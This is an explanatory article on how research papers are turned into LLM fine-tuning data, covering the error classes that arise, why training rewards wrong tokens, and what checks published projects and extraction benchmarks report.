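# Turning Research Papers into Fine-Tuning Data with a Large Language Model: Errors, Their Effects and the Checks

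## How a paper becomes a training example, and how it can go wrong

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a general model more useful in a specialty such as medicine or materials science. Much of the knowledge in such fields is in research papers, which someone has to convert into questions and answers. Developers increasingly use a frontier model for this, one of the most capable general-purpose language models available at a given date. This model, called the generator, reads all or part of a paper and writes training pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and the completion that the fine-tuned model should learn to give.

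The generator sometimes writes things that the paper does not contain, and fine-tuning teaches those along with the rest. An invented trial will serve as the example. Its equally invented paper contains this passage:

> We randomised 212 adults over 65, all already taking a diuretic, to the drug or to placebo. After 12 weeks, mean systolic blood pressure had fallen by 6 mm Hg on the drug and by 2 mm Hg on placebo. An earlier trial in adults aged 40 to 60 found a fall of 9 mm Hg on the drug [14].

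A correct training pair from this paper could have the prompt "In a 12-week trial in adults over 65 already taking a diuretic, how much more did the drug lower systolic blood pressure than placebo?" and the completion "The drug lowered it by 4 mm Hg more than placebo. Pressure fell by 6 mm Hg on the drug and by 2 mm Hg on placebo, in a trial of 212 people."

### From PDF to passages

The developer first chooses papers. The pipeline in *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) discards malformed texts, duplicates, supplements, errata and papers with fewer than three substantive sections. A language model then scores the rest from 1 to 10 for qualities such as soundness, novelty and clarity, and the pipeline keeps only papers that score at least 8. Discarding errata helps limit the set to complete papers, but if a journal has corrected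 a number in an erratum, the uncorrected paper stays in the set without its correction unless the developer matches the two beforehand.

Next the pipeline needs plain text, and most papers arrive as PDFs. *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (2025) reports that S2ORC, a large corpus of scientific papers, has 8.1 million papers parsed from PDFs and 1.5 million with LaTeX sources (the files used to typeset them). A PDF records where characters sit on a page, but often not which line follows which or which header applies to a table cell, so a parser has to work that out. GROBID, the standard parser for scholarly papers, is accurate on individual characters. *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026) describes its weak point as visually complex pages, where figures and tables break the reading order or their text ends up in nearby paragraphs.

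Other parsers recognise the text from an image of the page. Some miss the boundary between columns and mix their lines together, as happened in preliminary tests for *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026). They can also change a single digit, leaving a wrong figure that looks plausible. In a case from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), a document-reading model changed a shipping total of 426,370.00 dollars to 420,370.00, but copied the same amount correctly where the document spelled it out in words.

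Parsing errors can still occur when a PDF is uploaded straight to a model provider, because the provider's software parses the file where the user can't see it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) used this method for 536 papers and warns that some apparent model failures may be parsing errors.

The pipeline then splits the text into passages. Meta's *Synthetic Data Kit*, a tool for turning documents into fine-tuning data, by default cuts long documents into pieces of 4,000 characters with a 200-character overlap. *CMIP-Forge* (2026), a climate-science system, splits by section heading instead. It aims for pieces of up to 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), keeps the abstract separate and drops the reference list. Splitting can separate a result from its conditions. In a real paper, the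 methods section would give the age limit and the diuretic, while the results section might give only the 6 and the 2. A generator given only the results cannot state the conditions. Dropping the reference list also means that the "[14]" in the blood-pressure passage no longer identifies a source.

### Writing, storing and filtering the pairs

The generator receives a passage with instructions. Meta's sample prompt contains an instruction to write a set number of question-answer pairs "based ONLY on this text". Red Hat's *Chapter 4. Generate synthetic data* describes a similar tool with more steps. A model first writes summaries of the document, lists of relationships and lists of "atomic facts", then writes three question-answer pairs from each of these. The pipeline includes a verification step, but by then the pairs are two rewritings away from the document, and an error in a summary can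 pass into all three pairs written from it.

Most pairs also have to make sense without the paper. A model can't answer "How far did blood pressure fall in this study?" without seeing the study. *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale* (2025), which generates exam questions from papers to test models rather than train them, handles this with a prompt that prohibits references to the source text. The generator must then include the age group, the duration and the background treatment in the question, and it can omit or alter any of them.

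Writing several training examples from each claim multiplies any error in the claim. In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) had a strong model attach a verbatim quotation from the source to every claim as a precaution, then write eight differently worded training questions per claim. A wrong claim that gets through this process would produce eight wrong training pairs.

Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of a fine-tuning program, describes a pair as a record with two fields, "prompt" and "completion". Neither field has to identify the paper, so a developer who wants to trace a suspicious number later has to keep the passage and its origin with the pair, as *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale* does for its questions.

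Before training, a gate accepts or rejects each pair. Often another language model, the judge, scores each pair, and the gate drops those below a threshold, which is 7.0 in Meta's example configuration. The scoring criteria vary. The judge in *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale* rates clarity, accuracy, the plausibility of the wrong options and educational value. A clear, instructive question with a wrong number in its answer could score well on every criterion except accuracy.

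### Why fine-tuning rewards a wrong number

Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the stored completion more probable. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the completion. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token in view of the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with probability near 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, and an improbable token adds a lot. By default, Hugging Face's program computes the sum over the completion only and leaves out the prompt's tokens.

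The formula has no term for the paper. Suppose the model has no information about the trial and, after the words "fell by", assigns the digits 5 and 6 a probability of 0.05 each. The digit's token then adds −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss, whether the completion has the correct 6 or a parser has misread it as a 5. Raising the probability of the stored digit to 0.9 cuts that loss to about 0.1 in either case, so learning the wrong digit reduces the loss as much as learning the right one.

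Training can even raise the score of a wrong digit more strongly than that of the right one. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient for the model's raw score for each token, which sets the size and direction of the adjustment. The gradient is p − 1 for the stored token and p for every other token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. If the correct digit is 6, and the model gives 6 a probability of 0.60 and 5 a probability of 0.05, a correct pair gives 6 a gradient of −0.40, which raises its score modestly. A faulty pair that stores 5 gives 5 a gradient of −0.95, which raises its score more strongly, and in the same step gives 6 a gradient of +0.60, which lowers its score.

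Xie and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning treats every token as equally reliable. Some variants train less strongly on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, which would reduce the effect of the faulty pair. But a token may have low probability because it is bad or because it reflects knowledge that the model lacks and that fine-tuning is meant to supply. With new findings from papers, the second will often be the case.

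### Reading pairs and memory pairs

The prompt x may or may not include the source passage, which changes what the model learns. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) compares the two cases to open-book and closed-book exams. A reading pair keeps the passage in the prompt and trains the model to find and use the information in it. *SciRIFF* (2024), a collection of instruction data for scientific literature, is of this type, with inputs averaging more than 1,200 tokens and outputs about 140. A memory pair drops the passage, so the model can lower its loss only by storing the finding in its parameters. Red Hat's knowledge-tuning example and Figuerola Hurtado's question-answer pairs are both meant to do this. *RAFT* mixes the two types, removing the document that holds the answer from a fraction of the examples and leaving only irrelevant documents, to make the model memorise the answer.

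An error does different work in each. Take the completion "By 5 mm Hg". In a memory pair it teaches a false fact about the drug. In a reading pair whose prompt shows the correct 6, it teaches the model to give a figure that departs from the text on display, a habit that could in principle spread to other texts. (If the prompt shows the misparsed text, the reading pair is internally consistent and teaches accurate copying of a wrong number.)

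Reading pairs can also go wrong when the explanation is written from different passages than those in the prompt. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) used reactor handbooks and exam questions, not papers, but the same problem can arise with papers. A stronger model wrote explanations using one set of retrieved passages, and the training examples then paired those explanations with passages from a different search. As Hwang and colleagues recognised afterwards, the completion could assert facts absent from the text in its own prompt. Even if those facts were true, the pair would train the model to go beyond the text it is given.

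### The error classes

The table gives one faulty pair for each class, all from the invented trial. The first five prompts all begin "In a 12-week trial in adults over 65 already taking a diuretic", but the table leaves out those words.

| Error class | Prompt | Faulty completion | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-recognition error | … how far did systolic pressure fall on the drug? | By 5 mm Hg. | The parser read 6 as 5 and the generator copied it. |
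| Wrong value | … how far did systolic pressure fall on placebo? | By 3 mm Hg. | The parsed text has the correct 2; the generator changed it. |
| Invented content | … was the difference from placebo statistically significant? | Yes (p = 0.01). | The paper gives no p-value. |
| Misattribution within the paper | … how much more did systolic pressure fall on the drug than on placebo? | By 6 mm Hg. | 6 is the fall in the drug group; the difference is 4. |
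| Misattribution between papers | … what fall in systolic pressure did the investigators find on the drug? | 9 mm Hg. | The 9 comes from the earlier trial that the paper cites. |
| Overgeneralisation | Does the drug lower systolic pressure in adults? | Yes, by 4 mm Hg more than placebo. | The trial enrolled only people over 65. |
| Dropped condition | In adults over 65, how far did systolic pressure fall after 12 weeks on the drug? | By 6 mm Hg. | All of them were already taking a diuretic. |

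Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, found real errors similar to several of these while building a database of the optical properties of crystals from published papers. Their extraction software stored 110 as the value of one coefficient of cadmium telluride, but 110 was the label of a crystal direction. It also took a constant for gallium arsenide that a paper on another material had quoted for comparison, and recorded it as that paper's own measurement. It stored "below 50 K" as exactly 50 K.

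A text-recognition error and a wrong value look the same in a finished pair, and only the parsed text distinguishes them. Comparing the pair with the parsed text catches the wrong value, 3, but not the text-recognition error, 5, because the parsed text contains the same error. Searching the passage for the number doesn't catch either kind of misattribution, because the 6 and the 9 both occur there.

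Overgeneralisation and a dropped condition can be hard to tell apart. An overgeneralised claim asserts something about people the trial never enrolled, while a claim with a dropped condition leaves out a circumstance and lets the reader assume it does not matter. Two careful coders could disagree about how to label the diuretic example. Studies also use different labels. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) uses "overclaim" for exaggerated certainty as well as exaggerated scope, and its "attribution" errors include references to publications that do not exist, which belong under invented content in the table above.

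### What an error rate counts

Studies of extraction often score individual fields, the slots of a form such as sample size or dose. Others check each claim in a text or judge the whole prompt-completion pair, so the resulting percentages are not directly comparable. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer as failing if any one of its claims fails, so longer answers have more chances to fail. If a completion makes four independent claims and each is 97% likely to be right, the whole pair is right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. A 3% error rate per claim therefore becomes about 11% per pair with four claims and 26% with ten.

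Errors within a pair can be linked, although assuming they are independent simplifies the calculation. The correct blood-pressure completion makes four claims (the 4, the 6, the 2 and the 212). The 4 is the difference between the 6 and the 2, so misreading the 6 can make two claims wrong. Manoj and colleagues observe that errors cluster by paper and by extraction route. If the errors in a pair always occurred together, the pair error rate would stay at 3%. With four claims, it cannot exceed 12%, however the errors are distributed. Converting between the claim and pair error rates therefore requires the number of claims per pair and some idea of how errors cluster.

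The error rate also depends on other choices. An empty slot in a form may count as an error, but a generator that overlooks a finding writes no pair about it, so there is nothing to mark wrong. A wrong claim repeated in eight paraphrases can count as one error or eight. A rate measured before the gate describes the generator, while the residual error rate, the share of accepted pairs that are still wrong, describes the data the model trains on.

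### Faithful is not the same as true

A completion is faithful if the source passage supports it, whether or not it is true. If the trial's investigators had mistyped their own result, a completion that repeated the error would be faithful but false. If the generator had added that systolic pressure is the pressure while the heart contracts, the addition would be unfaithful even though it is true, because the passage does not contain it.

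Valjakka and colleagues turn this into two tests. An answer fails the faithfulness test if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. It fails the factual-correctness test only if the reference contradicts one of its claims or if a specific, checkable claim is untrue. The sentence about the heart fails the first test and passes the second. The word "hallucination" covers both kinds of failure, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the word's meaning widened from text not grounded in the input to include text that is wrong about the world.

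For pairs made from papers, faithfulness is the more practical test, since the passage is available to check against and the truth about a new drug may be unknown. However, it counts harmless additions as errors and misses the paper's own mistakes. It also depends on checking against the right text. The completion "By 5 mm Hg" matches the parsed copy of the passage, but the PDF has 6 mm Hg, so only a check against the PDF would reveal the error.

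## What published projects did and which checks they reported

Finding every kind of error in a training pair requires comparing it with the original paper, and a training set can hold hundreds of thousands of pairs. Developers who publish such datasets usually describe the generator, the filters and the trained model's benchmark scores, but say much less about how many pairs are wrong. Some had people check the test questions but not the training pairs.

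### Cheap models that imitate an expensive one

Running GPT-4, then OpenAI's frontier model, over thousands of full papers was expensive, so Xie, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *DARWIN Series*, used it for only a small part of the work. They collected papers in materials science, chemistry and physics, favouring highly cited ones and removing those on very similar topics. GPT-4 wrote question-answer pairs for a selection of them, the seed papers. They then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a much smaller open model, on the seed papers and their pairs so that it learned to write pairs as GPT-4 did. The fine-tuned Vicuna processed the remaining papers. Many were longer than the 2,048 tokens it could take at once, so they fed those in pieces, with a marker to show that more was coming.

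Xie, Wan and colleagues combined the resulting pairs with SciQ, an existing set of 13,679 science exam questions, to make more than 20,000 examples, and fine-tuned another open model, LLaMA-7B, on them. They judged their pairs more specific than those from an earlier method, in which GPT-3.5 generates and answers questions about an abstract, because their answers named particular chemical elements and numbers from the papers. But specific answers contain more details that could be wrong, and their account of the method doesn't include an error count. Fine-tuning trains Vicuna to reproduce any mistakes GPT-4 made in the seed pairs, and Vicuna, the weaker model, can add new ones when it generates pairs from papers that GPT-4 didn't process.

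Several of the same researchers developed the method further in *SciQAG* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which has two published versions, each with its own dataset. The first version used 123 seed papers and reported 960,000 pairs, although its ethics statement gives 96,000. The second used 426 seed papers and reported 188,042 pairs from 22,743 papers. Wan and colleagues give no reason for the smaller total. They took the papers' text from publishers' web files, which avoids many of the parsing errors that PDFs cause. For each paper, the fine-tuned Vicuna listed 15 keywords and then wrote ten question-answer pairs about them. These are memory pairs, so the instructions prohibit references to the paper.

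A second model then scored the output. The judge, GPT-4, rated pairs from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- relevance: the question is about information in the paper;
- agnosticism: the question does not refer to the paper's figures or tables;
- completeness: the answer covers the whole question and uses the paper's details;
- accuracy: the paper supports every claim in the answer;
- reasonableness: the answer is logical and does not contradict itself.

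Of the criteria GPT-4 scored, only accuracy corresponds to faithfulness. Wan and colleagues used the scores only to select pairs for the test set. They started with 12,000 pairs, ten for each of the 1,200 test papers, and dropped every pair that scored below 3 on any criterion. That left 8,531, so about 29% failed. They filtered the other 215,430 pairs only by removing those that contained "this paper" or "this study", which left 179,511 for training. The same generator wrote nearly all the pairs in both sets, so many of the training pairs would presumably have failed GPT-4's test too. Some of the 29% may have failed only because they mentioned the paper, and Wan and colleagues do not break the failures down by criterion, so the figure is not an error rate.

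They did check all the numbers automatically. In the second version, 27% of the answers contained numbers, and 99.15% of those numbers appeared in the source paper, up from 96.7% in the first version. A number missing from the paper may be invented or correctly calculated. In the blood-pressure example, the passage doesn't state the 4 mm Hg difference between drug and placebo, so this check would flag a correct answer. The check also misses numbers that appear in the paper but are attributed to the wrong thing in the answer, so the share of numbers used correctly could be lower than 99.15%.

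Two domain experts scored a sample of 100 pairs, ten from each of ten papers, on the same five criteria, and Wan and colleagues calculated how closely GPT-4's scores correlated with theirs. A high correlation means that GPT-4 and the experts tend to put the pairs in the same order. If GPT-4 gave every pair one point more than the experts did, the correlation would be perfect, but a pair that the experts rated 2 would still pass a threshold of 3. The experts' scores could have served as a small audit, but the published analysis measures their agreement with GPT-4 and doesn't report how many of the 100 answers were wrong. GPT-4 had also written the seed pairs, so a type of error that it fails to detect could get through both the writing and the scoring.

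In *iTRI-QA*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) instead had scientists with PhD-level expertise write 50 seed question-answer pairs about medical papers. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two small Llama models on up to 25 of these pairs, and experts scored the pairs that the models then generated on a scale from 0 to 15. Total scores ranged from 2 to 9 for the smaller model and from 2 to 10 for the larger. Some answers were fully correct, but Liu and colleagues do not report what share. Good seed pairs were evidently not enough to make such small models generate pairs reliably.

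### Experimental results as training labels

A training pair can record a finding as a label instead of stating it in words. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would work better. Each prompt describes two methods and lists the benchmarks for comparing them, and the completion is a label for the method that won on more of the benchmarks.

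Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a frontier model in 2024, read the PDFs of papers from ten AI conferences and extract methods and their scores, mainly from the results tables. Papers often describe competing methods briefly or unfavourably, so the pipeline fetched the papers that introduced those methods and dropped any method whose reference it could not find. The researchers compared methods only within the same paper, because two papers may use different settings. They also dropped ties and comparisons on fewer than three benchmarks, which left 6,000 pairs of methods for training and 1,585 for testing.

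Human annotators checked only the test pairs, not the training pairs. Sixteen computer science or electronic engineering students compared the test pairs with the original PDFs and corrected or removed the faulty ones. The most common error was a wrong "win condition". For example, Claude recorded that higher perplexity is better, when lower is better. The next most common errors were, in order, results that were wrong or did not exist in the paper, metric names recorded as benchmark names, and unfair comparisons in which one method was included only to mark an upper or lower limit.

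New annotators then reviewed random samples of 400 examples in four rounds. The share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last. If a reviewer found a mistake in an example, the reviewer gained $3 and the original annotator lost $3 of the $5 earned for it. The 11% seems to be the error rate after the first human pass. Wen and colleagues do not give the rate for Claude's raw output. The training pairs came from the same pipeline but had no human pass, so more than 11% of their labels could be wrong.

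Some extraction errors leave the label correct. Suppose method A beat method B on all three benchmarks in a comparison. If Claude reverses one result, A still wins by two to one and the label is right. If A had won by only two to one, reversing one of its wins would make the label wrong. These errors also come in groups, because if Claude mistakes whether higher or lower scores are better on a metric, the mistake affects every pair from that paper that uses the metric.

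Fine-tuning on the unchecked pairs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the checked test pairs from 51.9% to 77%. (A second table in the paper gives the starting point as 51.4%.) So the training labels were good enough to teach the model something that held for newer papers, but the gain doesn't show how many labels were wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on the same data with the same errors, rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%, a gain of about 9 percentage points compared with about 25 for GPT-4.1.

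Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used a similar extraction process and checked its output by hand, though they did not fine-tune a model. They started with 6,544 papers from leading economics journals. Claude 3 Opus (February 2024 version) picked out the papers that reported field experiments and filled in a form for each, with six items on the experiment's setting and one on its conclusions. In a separate session, Claude split the conclusions into single statements, then wrote two false alternatives for each, one with the effect reversed and one with no effect. A GPT model asked to choose the true statement from each set of three was right 78% of the time.

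The manual screening found 377 conclusions that were incomprehensible or did not exist in the original paper. Removing them left 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers. If the screening removed nothing else, Claude had written 1,638 conclusions, and 23% of them were unusable. Chen and colleagues do not say how many of the 377 were garbled and how many were invented, so the share of invented conclusions may be much lower. The model they used is also now more than two years old. The pipeline had no automated check on the conclusions, so without the manual screening all 377 would have stayed in the data.

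Chen and colleagues also removed the exact size of the effect from 86 of the remaining conclusions, so that "job training raises income by 30%" would become "job training raises income". This was reasonable for testing whether a model can predict the direction of an effect, but in fine-tuning data it would remove correct numbers along with some wrong ones.

### Abstracts and whole papers as raw material

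In some projects the literature is only one source among several. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Be.FM*, fine-tuned open models on a range of behavioural data to predict how people act. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists behavioural science literature as part of that training data. An overlapping team, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), gave more detail on making such data in *BehaviorBench*. They split each article's title and abstract into five parts: context, key idea, method, outcome and projected impact. They turned these into tasks such as recommending a method or predicting an outcome. Their fine-tuning set has 649,394 examples from experiments, surveys and the literature. The main text does not break this total down by source, name the model that split up the abstracts or describe a human check.

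Using abstracts avoids parsing tables and columns, but an abstract often omits conditions given in the methods section, so an example can be faithful to its source passage and still lack those conditions. "Projected impact" poses a different problem because it is usually what the researchers expect or hope for, not what they found. The benchmark scores these tasks with BLEURT, an automated measure of how close an answer is to a reference text. If the reference misstates the abstract, a model scores higher for repeating the misstatement than for answering correctly.

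In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (August 2026), a ByteDance team worked with whole papers and generated a smaller share of the text. The team kept the sections and abstracts of 1.8 million arXiv papers word for word. Qwen3.5 models in three sizes added a request for the paper, an overall plan, and deliberation before each section, written as if the author were deciding what to write next. This expanded the 30 billion tokens of paper text to between 57 and 60 billion, depending on the model. The team instructed the models to make every number, citation and claim in the added text recoverable from the paper. The deliberation is intentionally fictional, and the team acknowledges that the real authors' thinking is unknown.

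These writing trajectories were for continued pre-training, which is further training on documents before fine-tuning. The team made a separate fine-tuning set and screened it more strictly. They applied the paper-quality threshold of 8 out of 10 to this set, and about 218,000 papers remained after balancing by subject. Qwen3.6-27B then built each example backwards. For most tasks, it turned a passage into an answer, changing the wording as little as possible, wrote a request that the answer would satisfy, and then added the deliberation. Automated checks removed examples with formatting faults. A judge scored the rest, and the team kept only those that scored 9 or 10, with no listed problems and no major errors, such as distorted numbers.

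About 214,500 examples from 148,600 papers passed. The team had sampled three tasks per paper, about 654,000 in all, so perhaps two in three didn't reach the final set. It is unknown how many of those had factual errors. This check is much stricter than the phrase rule in *SciQAG*, but how well it works depends on what the judge could see. In 34% of the examples, the prompt contains the request but no text from the paper, and the published description doesn't make clear whether the judge had the source paper for these. Without the paper, the judge could assess only whether a claim sounded plausible. The manual spot checks the team describes were of its benchmark, PAW-Bench, not the fine-tuning set.

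The fine-tuning data helped most on PAW-Bench. When the team replaced 10,000 of the 20,000 writing examples in an existing training set with its own, the trained model's PAW-Bench score rose from 55.4 to 63.7 out of 100, but its scores on two other writing benchmarks, WritingBench and LongBench-Write, fell. PAW-Bench takes its tasks from papers in much the same way as the training set does, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the type of task. Faithfulness to the evidence makes up 31% of the quality score on tasks that include paper text, but only 6% on the half of the tasks that do not. On that half, a model could score higher by organising its answers better even if it invented slightly more.

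The pre-training results are further evidence that benchmark scores can't substitute for an error rate. Trajectories from the smallest generator (4 billion parameters) led to a higher writing average than those from the largest (27 billion), at 54.3 against 53.6. On Qasper, a test of questions about research papers, the largest generator's trajectories led to the higher score, at 43.0 against 38.5. Each set of trajectories has only one error rate, so a difference in error rate can't explain both rankings.

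### Human annotation instead of generated answers

The *SciRIFF* team decided against generated data, arguing that developers should first exhaust existing human-annotated data because generated data may be noisy. The dataset's 137,000 examples cover 54 tasks, including extracting information, checking claims and summarising, and take their answers from existing datasets. Researchers wrote the templates that turn each source dataset into instructions, and for 50 of the tasks they also wrote scripts to extract and format the annotated answers. A second author checked every template.

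No model writes the answers, so this process can't introduce invented findings the way a generator can. But the second author checked only the templates, not the individual examples, and with an average of about 2,500 examples per task, one unnoticed fault in a template or script could affect thousands. Mistakes in the original annotations also carry over. One of the source datasets uses peer reviews as its summaries of papers, and a reviewer may well write something that the paper doesn't support. The data can also cover only tasks that somebody has already annotated.

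The team did test one form of automation, by having GPT-4o write the templates. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 62.8 on held-out tasks after training with the researchers' templates and 28.0 after training with GPT-4o's. But the team tested each model with the same kind of template it had trained on, so the gap could reflect differences in the tests as well as the training. The experiment varied the instructions and kept the annotated answers the same, so it supports writing instructions carefully but provides little evidence about how often a generator misstates a paper.

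### The checks side by side

The last column covers checks of the data, not tests of the trained model.

| Project | Writer of the data | Source and size | Form | Filter | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARWIN, Xie, Wan and colleagues | GPT-4 for seed papers, then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B | Highly cited papers; over 20,000 examples, including SciQ | Question-answer pairs | Similar papers removed before generation | No error count in the account of the method |
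| SciQAG, second version, Wan and colleagues | GPT-4 for 426 seed papers, then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B | 22,743 papers; 188,042 pairs | Question-answer pairs without the paper | GPT-4 scores for the test set; a phrase rule for the training set | Two experts scored 100 pairs |
| iTRI-QA, Liu and colleagues | Experts for 50 pairs, then small Llama models | Medical papers | Question-answer pairs | Clean-up of format and length | Experts scored generated pairs |
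| AI research outcomes, Wen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ten conferences; 6,000 training and 1,585 test pairs | Two ideas and a label for the winner | No ties; at least three benchmarks | Test pairs only |
| Field experiments, Chen and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | 276 papers; 1,261 conclusions | Settings and conclusions, with no fine-tuning | No automated gate for conclusions | Manual screening removed 377 conclusions |
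| Follow-up to Be.FM, Huang and colleagues | Not named in the main text | 649,394 examples, of which the literature is one part | Abstracts in five parts | None in the main text | None in the main text |
| Fine-tuning set from *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* | Qwen3.6-27B | 148,600 papers; 214,500 examples | Writing and reading tasks | Judge's score of at least 9 and no listed problems | Benchmark only |
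| *SciRIFF* | Human annotators, with researchers' templates | Existing datasets; 137,000 examples | Tasks with the source text in the prompt | Selection of datasets | Second author checked every template |

None of these projects reports a residual error rate for its fine-tuning data. The two percentages from human checking do not measure it. Wen and colleagues' 2.5% applies to a test set that people had already corrected several times, and Chen and colleagues' 23% applies to conclusions that nobody had yet corrected.

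Cost explains some of this. At the $5 per example that Wen and colleagues paid, having people check all 6,000 of their training pairs would have cost $30,000, and checking all 179,511 training pairs in SciQAG would have cost about $900,000. Checking a random sample of 400 pairs, the size Wen and colleagues used in each round of review, would have cost $2,000.

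## Extraction accuracy measured against human coding

The nearest evidence on how often a generator misreads papers comes from evidence reviews, in which researchers collect the same items from many papers into a table. Several teams have had language models fill in the table and compared their entries with those of human coders. These studies test how well a model reads papers, not how well it writes pairs. A model could correctly enter the drug group's fall of 6 mm Hg in the blood-pressure trial, then leave out the diuretic when writing a question about that result. The model is also told which items to look for, whereas a generator often has to choose what to write about. Most of the studies score each cell of the table (one item from one paper) separately, and all of them measure raw output, before any gate.

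### Mostly explicit items in 43 psychology papers

In *Automating data extraction in meta-research* (May 2026), Simsa, Buts and colleagues tested five models on 43 papers in network psychometrics, a field that treats moods and symptoms as a network and estimates the links between them. Other researchers had already coded the papers for a review, and Simsa and colleagues used 18 of the items, ranging from the title and sample size to whether the authors had shared their code.

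Each model received a paper as a PDF, with a single prompt that defined all 18 items and the answer format. To limit guessing and make errors easier to find, the prompt required the model to answer "check" if it was unsure or could not find the information, and to quote the passage that each answer came from. Simsa and colleagues then graded the answers by hand. They accepted different wordings of the right answer, but counted a list as false if it had one element too many or too few.

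| Model | Correct | False | "Check" | False, as a share of answers other than "check" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 91.3% | 7.3% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 90.6% | 8.7% | 0.6% | 8.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.9% | 10.1% | 1.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.6% | 9.3% | 11.0% | 10.5% |

The last column matters most for training data, because a pipeline can write no pair when the model answers "check". GPT-5 mini has by far the lowest accuracy, mainly because it answered "check" so often. When it gave an answer, it was wrong about as often as Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Simsa and colleagues ran each model only once per paper, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. They had also refined the prompt on five papers from the same set, which may have raised the scores slightly.

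Accuracy varied more between items than between models. Averaged over the five models, it was 100% for the title, 98.1% for the sample size and 97.2% for the number of measurements per day. It was only 75.5% for the device that collected the data, and 72.6% for both the country and the software packages used to estimate the network. The "check" rule helped with some difficult items but not others. When asked whether the authors had shared their code, the models answered "check" 16.6% of the time and gave a false answer 8.1% of the time. They never answered "check" for the estimation packages, so the remaining 27.4% of their answers were all false.

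Simsa and colleagues did not test the prompt without its two rules, so their results don't show how many errors the rules prevented. Based on their experience writing the prompt, they advise developers to explicitly allow a model to abstain, because otherwise it tends to make up an answer when a paper doesn't contain one.

### A stricter scoring rule and harder items

Another benchmark from May 2026 produced much lower scores. Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, had four models extract 22 items from each of 91 papers on AI for brain imaging. Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the human reference in 56.4% of cells, Sonar Pro in 52.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 51.3% and GPT-5.2 in 46.5%. This was the same version of GPT-5.2 that scored 88.7% on the psychology papers, so a weaker model can't explain the gap.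 Sulaimanov and colleagues sent plain text without images or table layouts, rather than PDFs, but most of the gap probably comes from the scoring rule and the choice of items.

The scoring rule required an answer to match the reference exactly after software had standardised known abbreviations and number formats. All four models scored 0% on one item, the main performance result of the AI system. An answer could fail for giving a percentage where the reference had a decimal, or for listing results for several patient groups where the reference had only one. When Sulaimanov and colleagues judged the answers by meaning, the models had found the right result in 89.0% to 97.8% of the papers.

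Correcting that one item would raise each model's total by only about four points, but other items may also have been scored too low for the same reason. The journal name matched in only 28.6% to 34.1% of papers, though the models could probably find it. Sulaimanov and colleagues report scores based on meaning only for the performance result, so the models' true accuracy on the other items is unknown.

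The items were also harder overall. Seven of them, such as the year and whether the study used external data, had a short list of possible answers and needed little interpretation. The models scored 88.9% to 92.9% on these, close to the best totals on the psychology papers. They scored 47.0% to 63.3% on eight items of medium difficulty, and 2.7% to 15.5% on seven that required information from several sections or expert judgement. One of the most difficult items was whether the paper clearly described how the data were split for training and testing. Experts can disagree about that, so some of the errors may be differences of opinion.

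The same item, such as sample size, can be easy to extract from one set of papers and hard to extract from another. The psychology prompt asked for the sample size used in one analysis, and the models were right 98.1% of the time. In the neuroimaging papers, they had to distinguish the size of the main group from other numbers, and their scores ranged from 4.4% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Gemini. A generator faces the same problem. If the blood-pressure paper also reported how many people completed the trial, the question "How many people were in the trial?" would have two defensible answers.

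### Background items and outcomes

Training pairs about research findings resemble a review's outcome columns more than its columns for titles and dates. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, measured performance on the two kinds of column separately. They used 36 studies that informed a Japanese sepsis guideline, with 504 cells of background information, such as study design and participants, and 208 cells of outcomes, such as deaths. The article appeared in April 2026, but the team ran the models, which date from 2024, in May and June 2024.

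| Model | Background cells with no error | Outcome cells with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% |
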